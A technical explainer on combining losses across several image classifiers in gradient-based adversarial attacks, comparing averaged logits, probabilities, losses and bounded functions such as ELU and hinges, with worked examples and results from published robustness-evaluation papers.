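# Combining losses across several models in gradient-based adversarial attacks

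## What it means to fool several models with one perturbation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The change can be too small for a person to notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixels of a photograph by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, misclassified it.

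Most attacks of this kind compute how a model's output changes with each coordinate of the input (the gradient), then shift every coordinate in the direction that makes the model perform worse. An evaluator who measures a set of models often wants a single changed input that defeats several of them, but each model has its own gradient. The attack therefore needs an aggregation rule to turn these gradients into one update of the input, and the right rule depends on what counts as defeating the set.

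### Logits, probabilities and the margin

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The class with the highest logit is the model's prediction. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose a model with three classes is given a picture of a cat and returns logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability, here 0.41. The margin is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit of any other class, here 2 − 1 = 1. If a perturbation changes the logits to 1, 1.5 and 0, the probability of cat falls to 0.331, the cross-entropy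 rises to 1.10, the margin drops to −0.5, and the model classifies the picture as a dog.

Unlike cross-entropy, the sign of the margin determines whether the model is right. A model that gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and the other classes 0.35 and 0.25 is correct with a loss of 0.92, while one that gives the true class 0.45 and another class 0.54 is wrong with a lower loss of 0.80.

There is also some evidence that logit differences make better attack objectives. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) compared seven objectives and found a logit difference the most effective. Cross-entropy, which earlier work had mostly recommended, did worst, and the quality of the examples found differed by a factor of three between the best and worst objectives. But they were searching for the smallest perturbation that works, and they attributed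 the gap to the difficulty of balancing its size against the loss. An attack with a fixed perturbation budget doesn't have to balance the two, so the ranking may not fully carry over.

From here on, a positive margin means the model is still correct, a negative margin means the attack has fooled it, and the attack minimises margins. Many papers maximise a loss instead, so their formulas appear below with the sign reversed.

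### From one gradient step to many

An attack needs a limit on how much it can change the input, because otherwise an attacker could change the classifier's output by replacing a cat with a dog. The usual limit is a perturbation ball, the set of inputs x′ in which no coordinate differs from the original x by more than a budget ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the attacker can lighten or darken every pixel at once, each by up to 5% of the full range.

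The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, spends the whole budget in one step. Write m(x) for the margin at x and ∇m(x) for its gradient, which has one entry per coordinate. The method keeps only the sign of each entry and moves that coordinate by ε the other way:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇m(x))

If the margin were a linear function of the input, this would be the best possible move inside the ball, and the margin would fall by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. That sum grows with the number of coordinates, so many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. For a 28 by 28 pixel image with gradient entries that average 0.1 in size and an ε of 0.05, the margin would fall by 0.05 × 784 × 0.1, or about 3.9. Real networks are not linear, but they are often close enough for the method to work. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow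 and colleagues used an ε of 0.25 to raise the error rate of a shallow softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%.

The gradient at the starting point becomes a poor guide as the input moves away from it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient at each one. Their method, now usually called iterative FGSM or I-FGSM, starts from the original input and repeats

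xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ − α · sign(∇m(xₜ)))

where α is the step size and Clip returns any coordinate that has left the ball, or the valid range of pixel values, to the nearest allowed value. They set α to one unit on the 0–255 pixel scale and chose the number of steps by a rule of thumb, which gives 20 steps for an ε of 16. They also pointed out that neither the one-step nor the iterated method guarantees a misclassification.

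Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general method of taking a gradient step and then projecting the result back onto the allowed set. For the ball used here, the projection is the clipping above, so the update is the same as I-FGSM's. In practice, "PGD" usually means that update plus random starts. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is decent support for trusting PGD against one network, but their runs attacked one network's loss at a time, so they give no evidence about an objective that combines several networks' losses.

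### Targeted and untargeted attacks

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand. Carlini and Wagner note that an attacker could replace an untargeted attack by running a targeted attack for every wrong class and keeping the best result, though this takes more computation.

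With several models, the number of target combinations to try multiplies, because each model can have its own target. Ten classes leave nine wrong ones per model, which gives 81 combinations for two models and 729 for three. Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022), in *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, avoided trying them all when they looked for inputs that two small image classifiers both get wrong. Their targeted attacks fixed each network's rival class throughout the search as the one with the second-highest score on the original image. In their untargeted attack, the rival was whichever wrong class currently scored highest, which gives the margin defined above.

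Each attack ran 108,000 searches, combining the two networks' losses in the same way every time. Targeted FGSM found 18,523 shared errors, targeted I-FGSM found 25,131, and untargeted I-FGSM found 27,703. Most of the gain came from iterating, and removing the fixed target class increased the count by roughly another tenth.

### Four goals an evaluator may have

The strictest common goal is joint fooling, which means finding one input inside the ball that every model in the set misclassifies. The largest of the models' margins on that input must be negative. For two models, Amir and colleagues call such an input a mutual error. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, pursue joint fooling by minimising the largest of the models' losses, whereas the conventional approach minimises their average.

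The same input must fool every model. Each model may have its own adversarial examples in the ball even if no single point fools them all. Similarly, each pair among three models can have an input that fools both, even if no input fools all three. An evaluator who attacks the models separately and counts how often all the attacks succeed will therefore overstate how often one perturbation fools them all.

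Someone testing a deployed ensemble may care only about its combined answer, which could come from averaging the members' outputs or from a vote. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) defines a successful attack separately for each kind of ensemble. One kind answers only when all members agree and otherwise rejects the input, so the attacker must make every member predict the same wrong class. Joint fooling as defined here is looser, since the models may predict different wrong classes.

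Other systems pick one member at random for each query. The attacker cannot know which member will process the input, so they look for the perturbation in the ball that maximizes the probability of an error. This probability is the sum of the selection probabilities of all members with a negative margin.

The last goal is transfer, meaning success on a model that the attacker did not use to compute the perturbation. Fooling the available models is then useful only as a means to fool that one. Transfer is possible because different networks make similar mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues observed it between networks with different architectures and between networks trained on separate data. The models also often predicted the same wrong class. For example, a deep network and a simple softmax classifier did so on 84.6% of the adversarial digits that both misclassified.

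One input can meet some of these goals and miss others. Suppose three models, A, B and C, each choose between two classes. An ensemble averages their logits, a random draw picks one of the three with equal probability, and a fourth model, D, is never seen by the attacker. Because there are only two classes, the ensemble's margin is the mean of the three models' margins. All the numbers in this example are invented.

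| Input | Margin of A | Margin of B | Margin of C | All three wrong? | Ensemble's margin | Chance that a random member is wrong | Margin of unseen D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −6 | +1 | +1 | no | −1.33 (wrong) | 1/3 | +2 (correct) |
| Q | −0.5 | −0.5 | +4 | no | +1 (correct) | 2/3 | −0.3 (wrong) |
| R | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | yes | −0.1 (wrong) | 1 | +0.5 (correct) |

Input P makes the ensemble's averaged answer wrong by fooling one member badly, while the other two still classify it correctly. Input Q fools two members and the unseen model, D, but the averaged answer stays correct. Input R narrowly fools all three members, but D still classifies it correctly.

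In this table, the input that fools every member also fools the ensemble because there are only two classes. With more classes, an input can fool every member without fooling the ensemble. Suppose there are four classes, with the true class listed first, and three models have logits (2, 3, 0, 0), (2, 0, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 3). Every model is wrong with a margin of −1, but the averaged logits are (2, 1, 1, 1), so the ensemble is right.

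### Why the measurement matters

People combine models partly in the hope that they will make different errors. Amir and colleagues describe the extreme case in which ten networks behave identically on some region of inputs, so the ensemble is no more robust there than any one member. Goodfellow and colleagues came close to this case with twelve networks that differed only in the random choices made during training. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the examples aimed at the whole set and 87.9% of those aimed at a single member. These figures describe the ensemble's combined answer, so they do not show that all twelve networks failed together, but an attack on one member cannot fool the ensemble that often unless many of the others share its weakness.

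Training models to have different weaknesses can make an ensemble harder to fool. Jonas and Evans trained networks to resist different kinds of digit confusion, then tried to prove for each MNIST test image that no perturbation in the ball could change the averaged answer. They certified 72.7% of the images for a single model, 78.1% for an ensemble of two and 85.6% for an ensemble of ten.

A successful attack shows that a model has a real weakness, but a failed one could mean either that there was nothing to find or that the search was poor. Carlini and Wagner describe attacks as giving an upper bound on robustness, which is too loose to be useful when the attack is weak. They tested defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and their stronger attacks succeeded every time.

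Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, retested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks. In all but one case, they measured lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10%. AutoAttack can also miss weaknesses, as in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), where its success rate was at most 52% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, while that of an attack adapted to the defence exceeded 85%.

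With several models, the aggregation rule can also cause an attack to fail. When Amir and colleagues repeated their search for mutual errors with a complete verifier, a program that either finds such an input or proves that none exists, they found 49,978, compared with 27,703 for the best gradient attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) lists among its lessons that combining several networks into one defended network is "extremely error-prone", though a simple method often works once found. The simplest rule is to minimise the sum of the margins. In the table above, that sum is −4 at input P and −0.3 at input R, so the attack selects P over R, even though two of the three models are still correct at P.

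## Adding up probabilities, logits or losses, and why one model takes over

Most published attacks on several models use cross-entropy instead of margins. An attacker can then combine the models' probabilities, their logits or their losses. This choice changes how much each model influences the next step, and one common option gives the most influence to the models that are already wrong.

### Three places to merge the models

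Take K models and an input whose true class is y. Write lₖ for the logits of model k, pₖ for the probability it gives the true class, and wₖ for its weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. An untargeted attack then minimises one of these objectives:

- averaged probabilities: log(Σ wₖ pₖ)
- averaged logits: log of the true class's probability in softmax(Σ wₖ lₖ)
- averaged losses: Σ wₖ log pₖ

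Each is a cross-entropy with its sign reversed.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) proposed the first of the three rules, averaging probabilities, in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, because they expected an image that fools several known models to fool an unknown one too. They gave the formula for targeted attacks, which minimise −log(Σ wₖ qₖ), where qₖ is the probability that model k gives the target class and wₖ is that model's weight. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) then proposed averaging logits in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, and introduced averaged losses as a comparison. The weights could differ between models, but Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021) note in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* that experiments with all three rules set them to 1/K, where K is the number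 of models.

Dong and colleagues compared the rules on four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They held one model out and ran untargeted attacks on the other three, with a budget of 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Repeating this for each model and three attack methods gave twelve comparisons. With Inception v3 held out and I-FGSM as the attack, the success rate on the attacked models was 99.7% for averaged logits, 95.1% for averaged probabilities and 93.8% for averaged losses. Averaging losses had the lowest success rate on the attacked models in all twelve comparisons. Averaging logits had the highest in ten and was within 0.3 points of the highest in the other two. Dong and colleagues don't report how often one image fooled all three models, so we can't tell from these figures which rule does that most often.

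Averaging logits with equal weights is still common. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) uses it to test a new attack on pairs of models, and *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) adopts it for its "simplicity and effectiveness". *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* (2025) objects that fixed weights don't account for how each model's contribution changes during the attack. All three papers aim for transfer rather than joint fooling.

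### One badly fooled model can carry the average

To find an input that fools several models at once, an evaluator might merge them into one large network and attack that. Amir and colleagues call this approach naive because badly fooling one model may be enough to fool the merged network, as at input P in the earlier table.

When logits are averaged, one model's influence on the result has no limit. Suppose 100 models each choose between two classes, and 99 of them are correct with a margin of 1. If the last one has a margin of −100, the average is −0.01 and the merged network is wrong.

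Probabilities can't fall below 0, so one model can lower the average only so far. If one of ten two-class models gives the true class a probability of 0, the averaged answer is wrong only if the other nine average less than 0.556. With two models this limit matters little, since probabilities of 0.05 and 0.90 average to 0.475, which makes the averaged answer wrong even though the second model is right. But an attack that continues after the averaged answer is wrong can bring the average close to 0 only by lowering every model's probability. For ten two-class models, an average below 0.05 guarantees that all ten are wrong, because a single model at 0.5 would contribute 0.05, whereas no value of the averaged logits guarantees this.

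A lopsided result is acceptable if the evaluator only wants to break the combined answer. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) tested several ways of doing this against an ensemble of four networks. Following the mean of the four losses worked best, slightly better than following a randomly chosen network at each step and much better than following the largest loss. Clipping each network's loss weakened the attack. These results fit the arithmetic above, since a limit on each loss also limits how far one badly fooled network can shift the average.

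### The argument for averaging losses

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2017 contest at the machine-learning conference NIPS, in which attacks and defences from different teams competed. The FatFingers team, which came third among 65 entries in the targeted track, argued for averaging losses instead of probabilities.

Their argument rests on Jensen's inequality. The logarithm is a concave function, so the log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs. With equal weights and a minus sign in front, this becomes

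−log((1/K) Σ qₖ) ≤ −(1/K) Σ log qₖ

The left side is the targeted loss with averaged probabilities, and the right side is the averaged loss. A targeted attack tries to make the left side small, and it can do so by making the right side small, because the left side never exceeds the right. The team made the swap because the left side couples all the models inside one logarithm, which makes it hard to optimise. On the right, each model has its own term.

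Suppose two models give the target class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on one input, and both give it 0.5 on another. The average probability is 0.5 for both inputs, so the cross-entropy loss computed from it is 0.69 for both. Averaging the two models' losses instead gives 1.20 for the first input and 0.69 for the second, so minimising the averaged loss favours the input on which neither model gives the target class a very low probability.

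In the FatFingers team's plot of targeted success, averaging losses does better than averaging probabilities at the same number of iterations. This is only one comparison, made by the team that chose the method. Dong and colleagues, who won the same track, averaged logits and scored 0.402 against 0.368 for FatFingers, but the two entries also used different models and update rules, so we can't tell from the ranking which way of merging is better.

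The argument doesn't carry over to untargeted attacks, which try to make the cross-entropy of the true class large. Raising an upper bound does nothing to raise the quantity below it. Take two inputs and two models with two classes each:

| Input | True-class probabilities | Averaged loss | Loss of averaged probabilities | Both models wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.9 and 0.0001 | 4.66 | 0.80 | no |
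| T | 0.1 and 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.30 | yes |

An untargeted attack that averages losses would choose S over T, even though the first model still gives the right answer a probability of 90% at S. If the attack averaged probabilities instead, it would choose T.

### How hard each model pulls

The same problem shows up in the gradients. The derivative of log p with respect to the true logit is 1 − p, which is small while the model is confident and correct and approaches 1 as the model becomes confidently wrong. It is 0.99 for a fooled model with p = 0.01 and 0.01 for a correct model with p = 0.99, so under averaged losses the gradient on the fooled model's true logit is 99 times as large.

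With two classes, log p depends only on the margin, so 1 − p is also the factor that multiplies the model's margin gradient. This factor, including the model's share of the average, is its effective weight in the combined update. For two models with equal weights, the rules give:

| What the attack averages | Effective weight of model k | Fooled model, p = 0.01 | Correct model, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
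| Losses | ½ (1 − pₖ) | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Logits | ½ (1 − p of the merged model) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probabilities | ½ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / average p | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Raw margins | ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A sign-based attack ignores the overall size of the combined gradient, so only the ratio within each row matters. Averaging logits or raw margins always gives equally weighted models the same factor, no matter how badly one of them already misclassifies the input. One model can still have more influence than another if its margin changes faster with the input.

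Averaging probabilities weights each model's gradient by p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, so badly fooled models and confidently correct ones both get little weight. If the correct model in the table had p = 0.6, its gradient would get about 24 times the weight of the fooled model's.

Imbalance can begin before the attack has fooled any model. Suppose two models classify the original image correctly, one with p = 0.999 and the other with p = 0.7. The less confident model pulls 300 times as hard with averaged losses and about 210 times as hard with averaged probabilities, so the first steps mostly follow the model that was already easier to fool. With averaged losses, its pull then grows as the attack succeeds against it. This may partly explain why averaged losses came last on the attacked models in the ImageNet comparison, though the experiment didn't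 isolate the cause.

Under a targeted cross-entropy, the effect reverses. The pull on the target logit is 1 − q, where q is the probability of the target class, so a model that gives the target 0.01 pulls 99 times as hard as one that already gives it 0.99. Averaging probabilities loses this advantage because the pull becomes proportional to q(1 − q). A model at q = 0.5 then pulls 25 times as hard as one at q = 0.01, which needs the most work. FatFingers favors averaging losses, which therefore makes sense for its targeted attack, but copying that choice into an untargeted attack would be a mistake.

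An untargeted attack can avoid the problem by using a different loss. Liu and colleagues minimised −log(1 − p), whose gradient with respect to the true logit has magnitude p instead of 1 − p. If an attacker summed this loss over the two models in the table, the gradient would be 99 times as large for the correct model as for the fooled one. The phrase "untargeted attack on the sum of the losses" is therefore incomplete, because the choice of loss can determine which model has the most influence on the search.

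### What happened in experiments

Liu and colleagues attacked four of five ImageNet classifiers at a time on 100 images, averaging the models' probabilities with equal weights, and reported results for each model separately. When they left out ResNet-101, their targeted attack made VGG-16 predict the target class on 98% of the images, but ResNet-50 on only 69%. So all four models predicted the target together on at most 69% of the images. They suggest that attacking the averaged probabilities provides "no direct supervision" to mislead any individual model.

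However, this gap is weak evidence that VGG-16 dominated ResNet-50. The attack computed a separate update for each model with Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradient, and then added the four updates together. This evens out the models' influence to some extent, so ResNet-50 may have been harder to steer towards the target.

Their untargeted attack, however, fooled every attacked model on every image in all five runs. Besides using a different loss, it could make large changes to the images. The root-mean-square change per pixel was about 17 on the 0–255 scale, which is more than any perturbation in a ball with an ε of 16 can reach. A crude aggregation rule may be good enough when perturbations can be that large, and a weakness in the rule is more likely to matter when the budget is tight.

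Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks of the competition, worked with a tighter budget and used an equally weighted average of the untargeted cross-entropies. According to Kurakin and colleagues, he noticed that attacks on ordinary networks usually succeeded within three or four rounds, while networks trained on adversarial examples took longer. He found little benefit in keeping the already fooled ordinary networks in later rounds, so he chose by trial and error which classifiers to include in each round. The calculation above gives a stronger reason to drop the fooled networks, since they have the most influence on the combined gradient under his loss.

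FatFingers also dropped models from the sum once their loss was small enough, but mainly to save computation, since in a targeted attack those models contribute very little to the gradient.

### An example where the sum leads away from the answer

The following example is constructed. Two models each choose between two classes, and the input has two coordinates, x and y, which the attacker can set anywhere from −3 to 3. The search starts at (0, 0), and the margins are

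m₁ = 1 − 3x + y

m₂ = 1 + x − y

Both margins are 1 at the start, so both models are correct. Raising x lowers the first margin three times as fast as it raises the second, while changes in y help one model exactly as much as they hurt the other. The sum of the margins is 2 − 2x. Its gradient is −2 for x and 0 for y, so the attack raises x and leaves y alone. With a step size of 0.5, the search goes as follows:

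| Step | Point | m₁ | m₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | (2, 0) | −5 | 3 | −2 |
| 6 | (3, 0) | −8 | 4 | −4 |

The first step fools model 1. The other five make model 1 more wrong and model 2 harder to fool, because each step lowers the first margin by 1.5 and raises the second by only 0.5. The attacker could also reach (1.5, 3), where both margins are −0.5 and both models are fooled. But the margins there sum to −1, so the attack's objective rates that point worse than (3, 0).

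A better optimiser wouldn't help, because the objective itself is wrong. The sum reaches its minimum of −4 wherever x = 3, and at all of those points the second margin is 4 − y, which is at least 1.

Random starts help only a little. The inputs that fool both models form a triangle with corners at (1, 2), (1.33, 3) and (2, 3), which covers less than 1% of the square. Since y never changes during a run, a search with small steps crosses the triangle from about one in eight random starting points, then continues to x = 3. An evaluator who checks only the last point of each run would count these runs as failures.

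Averaging logits gives the same path, because the merged model's margin is 1 − x. Averaging cross-entropies is worse because, after the first step, 1 − p is 0.62 for the fooled model and 0.18 for the correct one, so their gradients in y no longer cancel. The attack starts to lower y, away from the triangle, and ends at (3, −3) with margins of −11 and 7. Averaging probabilities comes closest of the three, because its objective is lowest near (2.1, 3), where the margins are about −2.3 and 0.1 and the second model is only just correct.

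The example was built to make the cancellation in y exact, but *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes a similar effect among large numbers of real models, whose conflicting gradients can average out to zero. In the example, if the attack applies the ELU function to each margin before adding them, the sum is lowest at a point where both models are wrong. ELU leaves positive margins unchanged and keeps negative ones above −1.

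## Passing each model's loss through a bounded smooth function

*Fast and Accurate Deep Network Learning by Exponential Linear Units (ELUs)* (Clevert, Unterthiner and Hochreiter, 2015) introduced ELU as an activation function, the nonlinear step that a neural network applies to the value of each unit. ELU levels off below zero, so its output changes little as a negative input becomes more negative. An attacker who applies ELU to the models' margins therefore gains little by pushing a model further once it is wrong.

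### The ELU regulator

Amir and colleagues built their search for mutual errors on this idea. Their attacks minimise

R(x) = Σ ELU(mₖ(x))

where mₖ is the loss of network k. They call a function used in this way a regulator function, and they wanted one that would "discount (but not ignore)" the networks that the attack has already fooled. A network that is still correct counts in full. One that is only just wrong loses a little of its influence, and one that is badly wrong loses nearly all of it.

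The loss inside ELU is the logit of the true class minus that of a rival class. Two of the three attacks use the fixed rival described earlier, one with a single FGSM step and the other with I-FGSM. The third runs I-FGSM with the current rival, so its loss is the margin.

The regulator has no effect in the one-step attack. The search starts from an image that both networks classify correctly, so both losses are positive, ELU returns them unchanged, and the step is the same as for a plain sum. The iterated version with the same fixed rivals takes more steps, and its regulator can have an effect. The extra mutual errors it found may therefore be partly due to ELU or entirely due to the extra steps.

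Fixing the rival also weakens the regulator. Suppose a network's logits change to 2 for the true class, 1 for the original runner-up and 3 for a third class. The network now misclassifies the input, but its fixed-rival loss is still +1, so the attack keeps giving it full weight. If the loss used the current rival, which is the third class, it would be −1 and the weight would fall to 0.37.

Amir and colleagues say they believe the sum of ELUs is a successful regulator because of the function's shape. They did not run the same attacks with a plain sum or with a function that ignores fooled networks completely, so their results don't measure how much ELU helped. Their counts show that attacks with ELU can find mutual errors, and the comparison with a verifier shows that these attacks miss many.

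### The slope is the weight

We can learn more from the gradient. If an attack minimises Σ f(mₖ) for some function f, the chain rule gives its gradient as

Σ f′(mₖ) ∇mₖ

so the effective weight of model k is the slope of f at that model's current margin. The value of f doesn't matter for the next step. The table gives the slopes of six functions at four margins, from clearly correct to clearly wrong.

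| Function | Margin 3 | Margin 0.5 | Margin −0.5 | Margin −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge: max(m, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ELU | 1 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.050 |
| Softplus: ln(1 + eᵐ) | 0.953 | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0.047 |
| Sigmoid: 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) | 0.045 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.045 |
| Tanh | 0.010 | 0.786 | 0.786 | 0.010 |

The identity gives the plain sum of margins, which weights every model equally. The hinge gives a model zero weight as soon as it is wrong. ELU treats correct models as the identity does, but gives a wrong model a weight of eᵐ, which falls by a factor of 2.7 for every unit the margin drops. Softplus is a more gradual version of the hinge. *How important are activation functions in regression and classification?* (2022), a survey, lists softplus as infinitely differentiable, whereas ELU has only a continuous first derivative. This is enough for a gradient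 attack because it doesn't use second derivatives.

Some of these functions are equivalent to familiar rules. With two classes, the sigmoid of the margin is the probability p of the true class, so summing sigmoids points the search in the same direction as averaging probabilities. Softplus of the margin equals −log(1 − p), the loss that Liu and colleagues used for their untargeted attack. The cross-entropy attack that averages log p has slopes of 0.047, 0.378, 0.622 and 0.953 at the four margins, which are the values in the softplus row in reverse order. Its objective has an upper limit of 0 but no lower limit, and joint fooling needs a lower limit.

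### Bounds on one side and on both

A lower bound limits what an attack can gain from one model. ELU never falls below −1, so ten badly fooled models can lower the sum by at most 10, and a single model with a margin of 12 adds more than they can subtract together. ELU has no upper bound, and its slope stays at 1 however far a model is from being fooled.

The sigmoid and tanh also level off at the top, so they give little weight to the models that are furthest from being fooled. Suppose two models are both correct, with margins of 6 and 1. The sigmoid's slopes at these margins are 0.0025 and 0.197, so the model that is closer to being fooled gets about 80 times the weight. Tanh is steeper in the middle and flatter at the ends, so its slopes differ by a factor of about 17,000. An attack that uses either function will mostly follow the easier model and can leave the other model's margin unchanged.

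Carlini and Wagner found that an upper bound on the loss made attacks on a single network less successful. Their seven objectives included a hinge and a softplus, each applied to a difference of logits and to a difference of probabilities, which is bounded. On MNIST, both logit versions found an adversarial example every time. For target classes of average difficulty, the probability versions succeeded on between 44% and 74% of the inputs, depending on how the search kept the pixel values in range. The hinge and the softplus on logits performed almost equally well, with average perturbations that differed by less than 2% for those targets.

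They attribute the failures to the shape of the softmax. Between an original image and an adversarial one, the target's logit changes roughly linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. For the cross-entropy objective, they measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, which is about half a million times larger. A fixed ball removes the earlier balancing problem, but the flat part causes trouble again with several models, because one model's small gradient can be outweighed by the larger gradients of the others.

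*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about single networks. It recommends objectives that use logits directly, because logits mostly change linearly, whereas a loss value can change exponentially and become too small to guide the search.

Bounding each loss on both sides can still make sense if the attacker doesn't need to fool every model. The sum of sigmoids smoothly approximates the number of models that are still correct. To minimise that number, the attacker can reasonably concentrate on the models near the decision boundary and give up on the hopeless ones, which it can't do if it has to fool them all.

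### Hard cutoffs

Several attacks before Amir and colleagues' used a hard cutoff instead of a gradual discount. Carlini and Wagner's final version replaces the logit difference with max(m, −κ), where the attacker chooses κ. (Their formula is for a chosen target class, but the cutoff works the same way for the margin.) The slope is 1 until the margin reaches −κ and 0 after that. They set κ to 0 for their main attacks, which gives the hinge, and suggested larger values for producing examples that the network misclassifies with high confidence. They attacked one network at a time. With several networks, a κ of 2 would keep the attack pushing each one until it was wrong by 2, and then the attack would stop pushing that network.

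Dong, Zhang and Yu (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, describe the entry that came second in the untargeted track of the 2018 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD). Their loss for each model is the gap between the two highest probabilities, with a plus sign while the model is correct and a minus sign when it is wrong, so it already lies between −1 and 1. They had noticed that once an example fooled a model, it fooled that model more strongly within a few iterations. To stop the search from drifting towards one of the models, they replaced each model's loss with max(γ, loss), with γ set to −0.9.

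With two classes, a gap of −0.9 means that the true class has a probability of 0.05 and the margin is about −2.9. The slope of the loss there is 0.095, down from 0.5 at the decision boundary. The probability difference has therefore already removed about four fifths of a fooled model's influence, and the cutoff removes only the rest. Like every two-sided bound, the probability difference also has the weakness of giving little weight to models that are confidently correct. The entry fooled each of two ImageNet models on more than 99% of the competition's images, compared with about 95% for the previous year's winning method. This result isn't evidence that the cutoff works, because the entry trained a network to generate perturbations instead of searching for each image separately, and the three didn't test it without the cutoff.

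The best theoretical case for a hard cutoff comes from Perdomo and Singer's *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019). They study two-class linear classifiers and perturbations of limited total length. They prove that finding the best perturbation against a large set of classifiers is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. However, the problem becomes much easier if some allowed perturbation fools all the classifiers. The weighted sum of hinges is then zero where every model is wrong or on its decision boundary, and positive everywhere else. It is also convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. Projected gradient descent gets within any chosen δ of the minimum value in a number of steps proportional to ε²/δ².

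A loss within δ of zero doesn't guarantee that every model is fooled, because one could still be correct by a tiny margin. But the theorem shows that, for linear models, the hinge loss is minimized where all of them are fooled.

For neural networks, they used a different function:

max(2(σ(m) − 0.5), 0)

where σ is the sigmoid. This equals 0 once the model is wrong and never exceeds 1. They needed losses between 0 and 1 because they go on to reweight the models over many rounds, and the guarantee for that procedure assumes such losses. The price is the same flattening at the top that the sigmoid has, with the same 80-fold difference between margins of 6 and 1.

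Even so, it did well with fixed equal weights. Perdomo and Singer attacked five ImageNet networks on 100 images that all five had classified correctly. They recorded the highest accuracy among the five models for each image, then averaged over the images. This average was 36% for their attack and 55% for an attack on the averaged logits. When an attack produces one perturbation per image, the average is the share of images that at least one model still classified correctly, so the attacks fooled all five models on 64% and 45% of the images, respectively.

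This is one of the few published comparisons that measure joint fooling on real networks, and in it a function that drops fooled models did better than a plain average. Some of the gap may come from the optimiser, though, because the averaged-logit attack used a momentum method set to about five iterations, while the other ran projected gradient descent for 40.

### The two-model example again

In the last section's example, the margins are m₁ = 1 − 3x + y and m₂ = 1 + x − y, and the attacker can set x and y anywhere from −3 to 3. A plain sum led to (3, 0), where model 1 is wrong by 8 and model 2 is still correct by 4.

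ELU moves the minimum. Its slope never decreases as the margin grows, so it is convex, and a sum of ELUs of linear margins has no misleading local minima. The lowest point lies on the edge y = 3, where the margins are 4 − 3x and x − 2. Both are negative for x between 1.33 and 2, and the two models' pulls on x balance when

3e⁴⁻³ˣ = eˣ⁻²

which gives x = (6 + ln 3)/4 = 1.775. The margins there are −1.32 and −0.23, so both models are wrong. The sum of ELUs is −0.94 at this point and 3.00 at (3, 0).

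A sign-based search with a step size of 0.25 takes 14 steps to fool both models:

| Step | Point | m₁ | m₂ | Weight of model 1 | Weight of model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 4 | (1, 0.5) | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 8 | (1, 1.5) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 12 | (1.5, 2.5) | −1 | 0 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 14 | (1.5, 3) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

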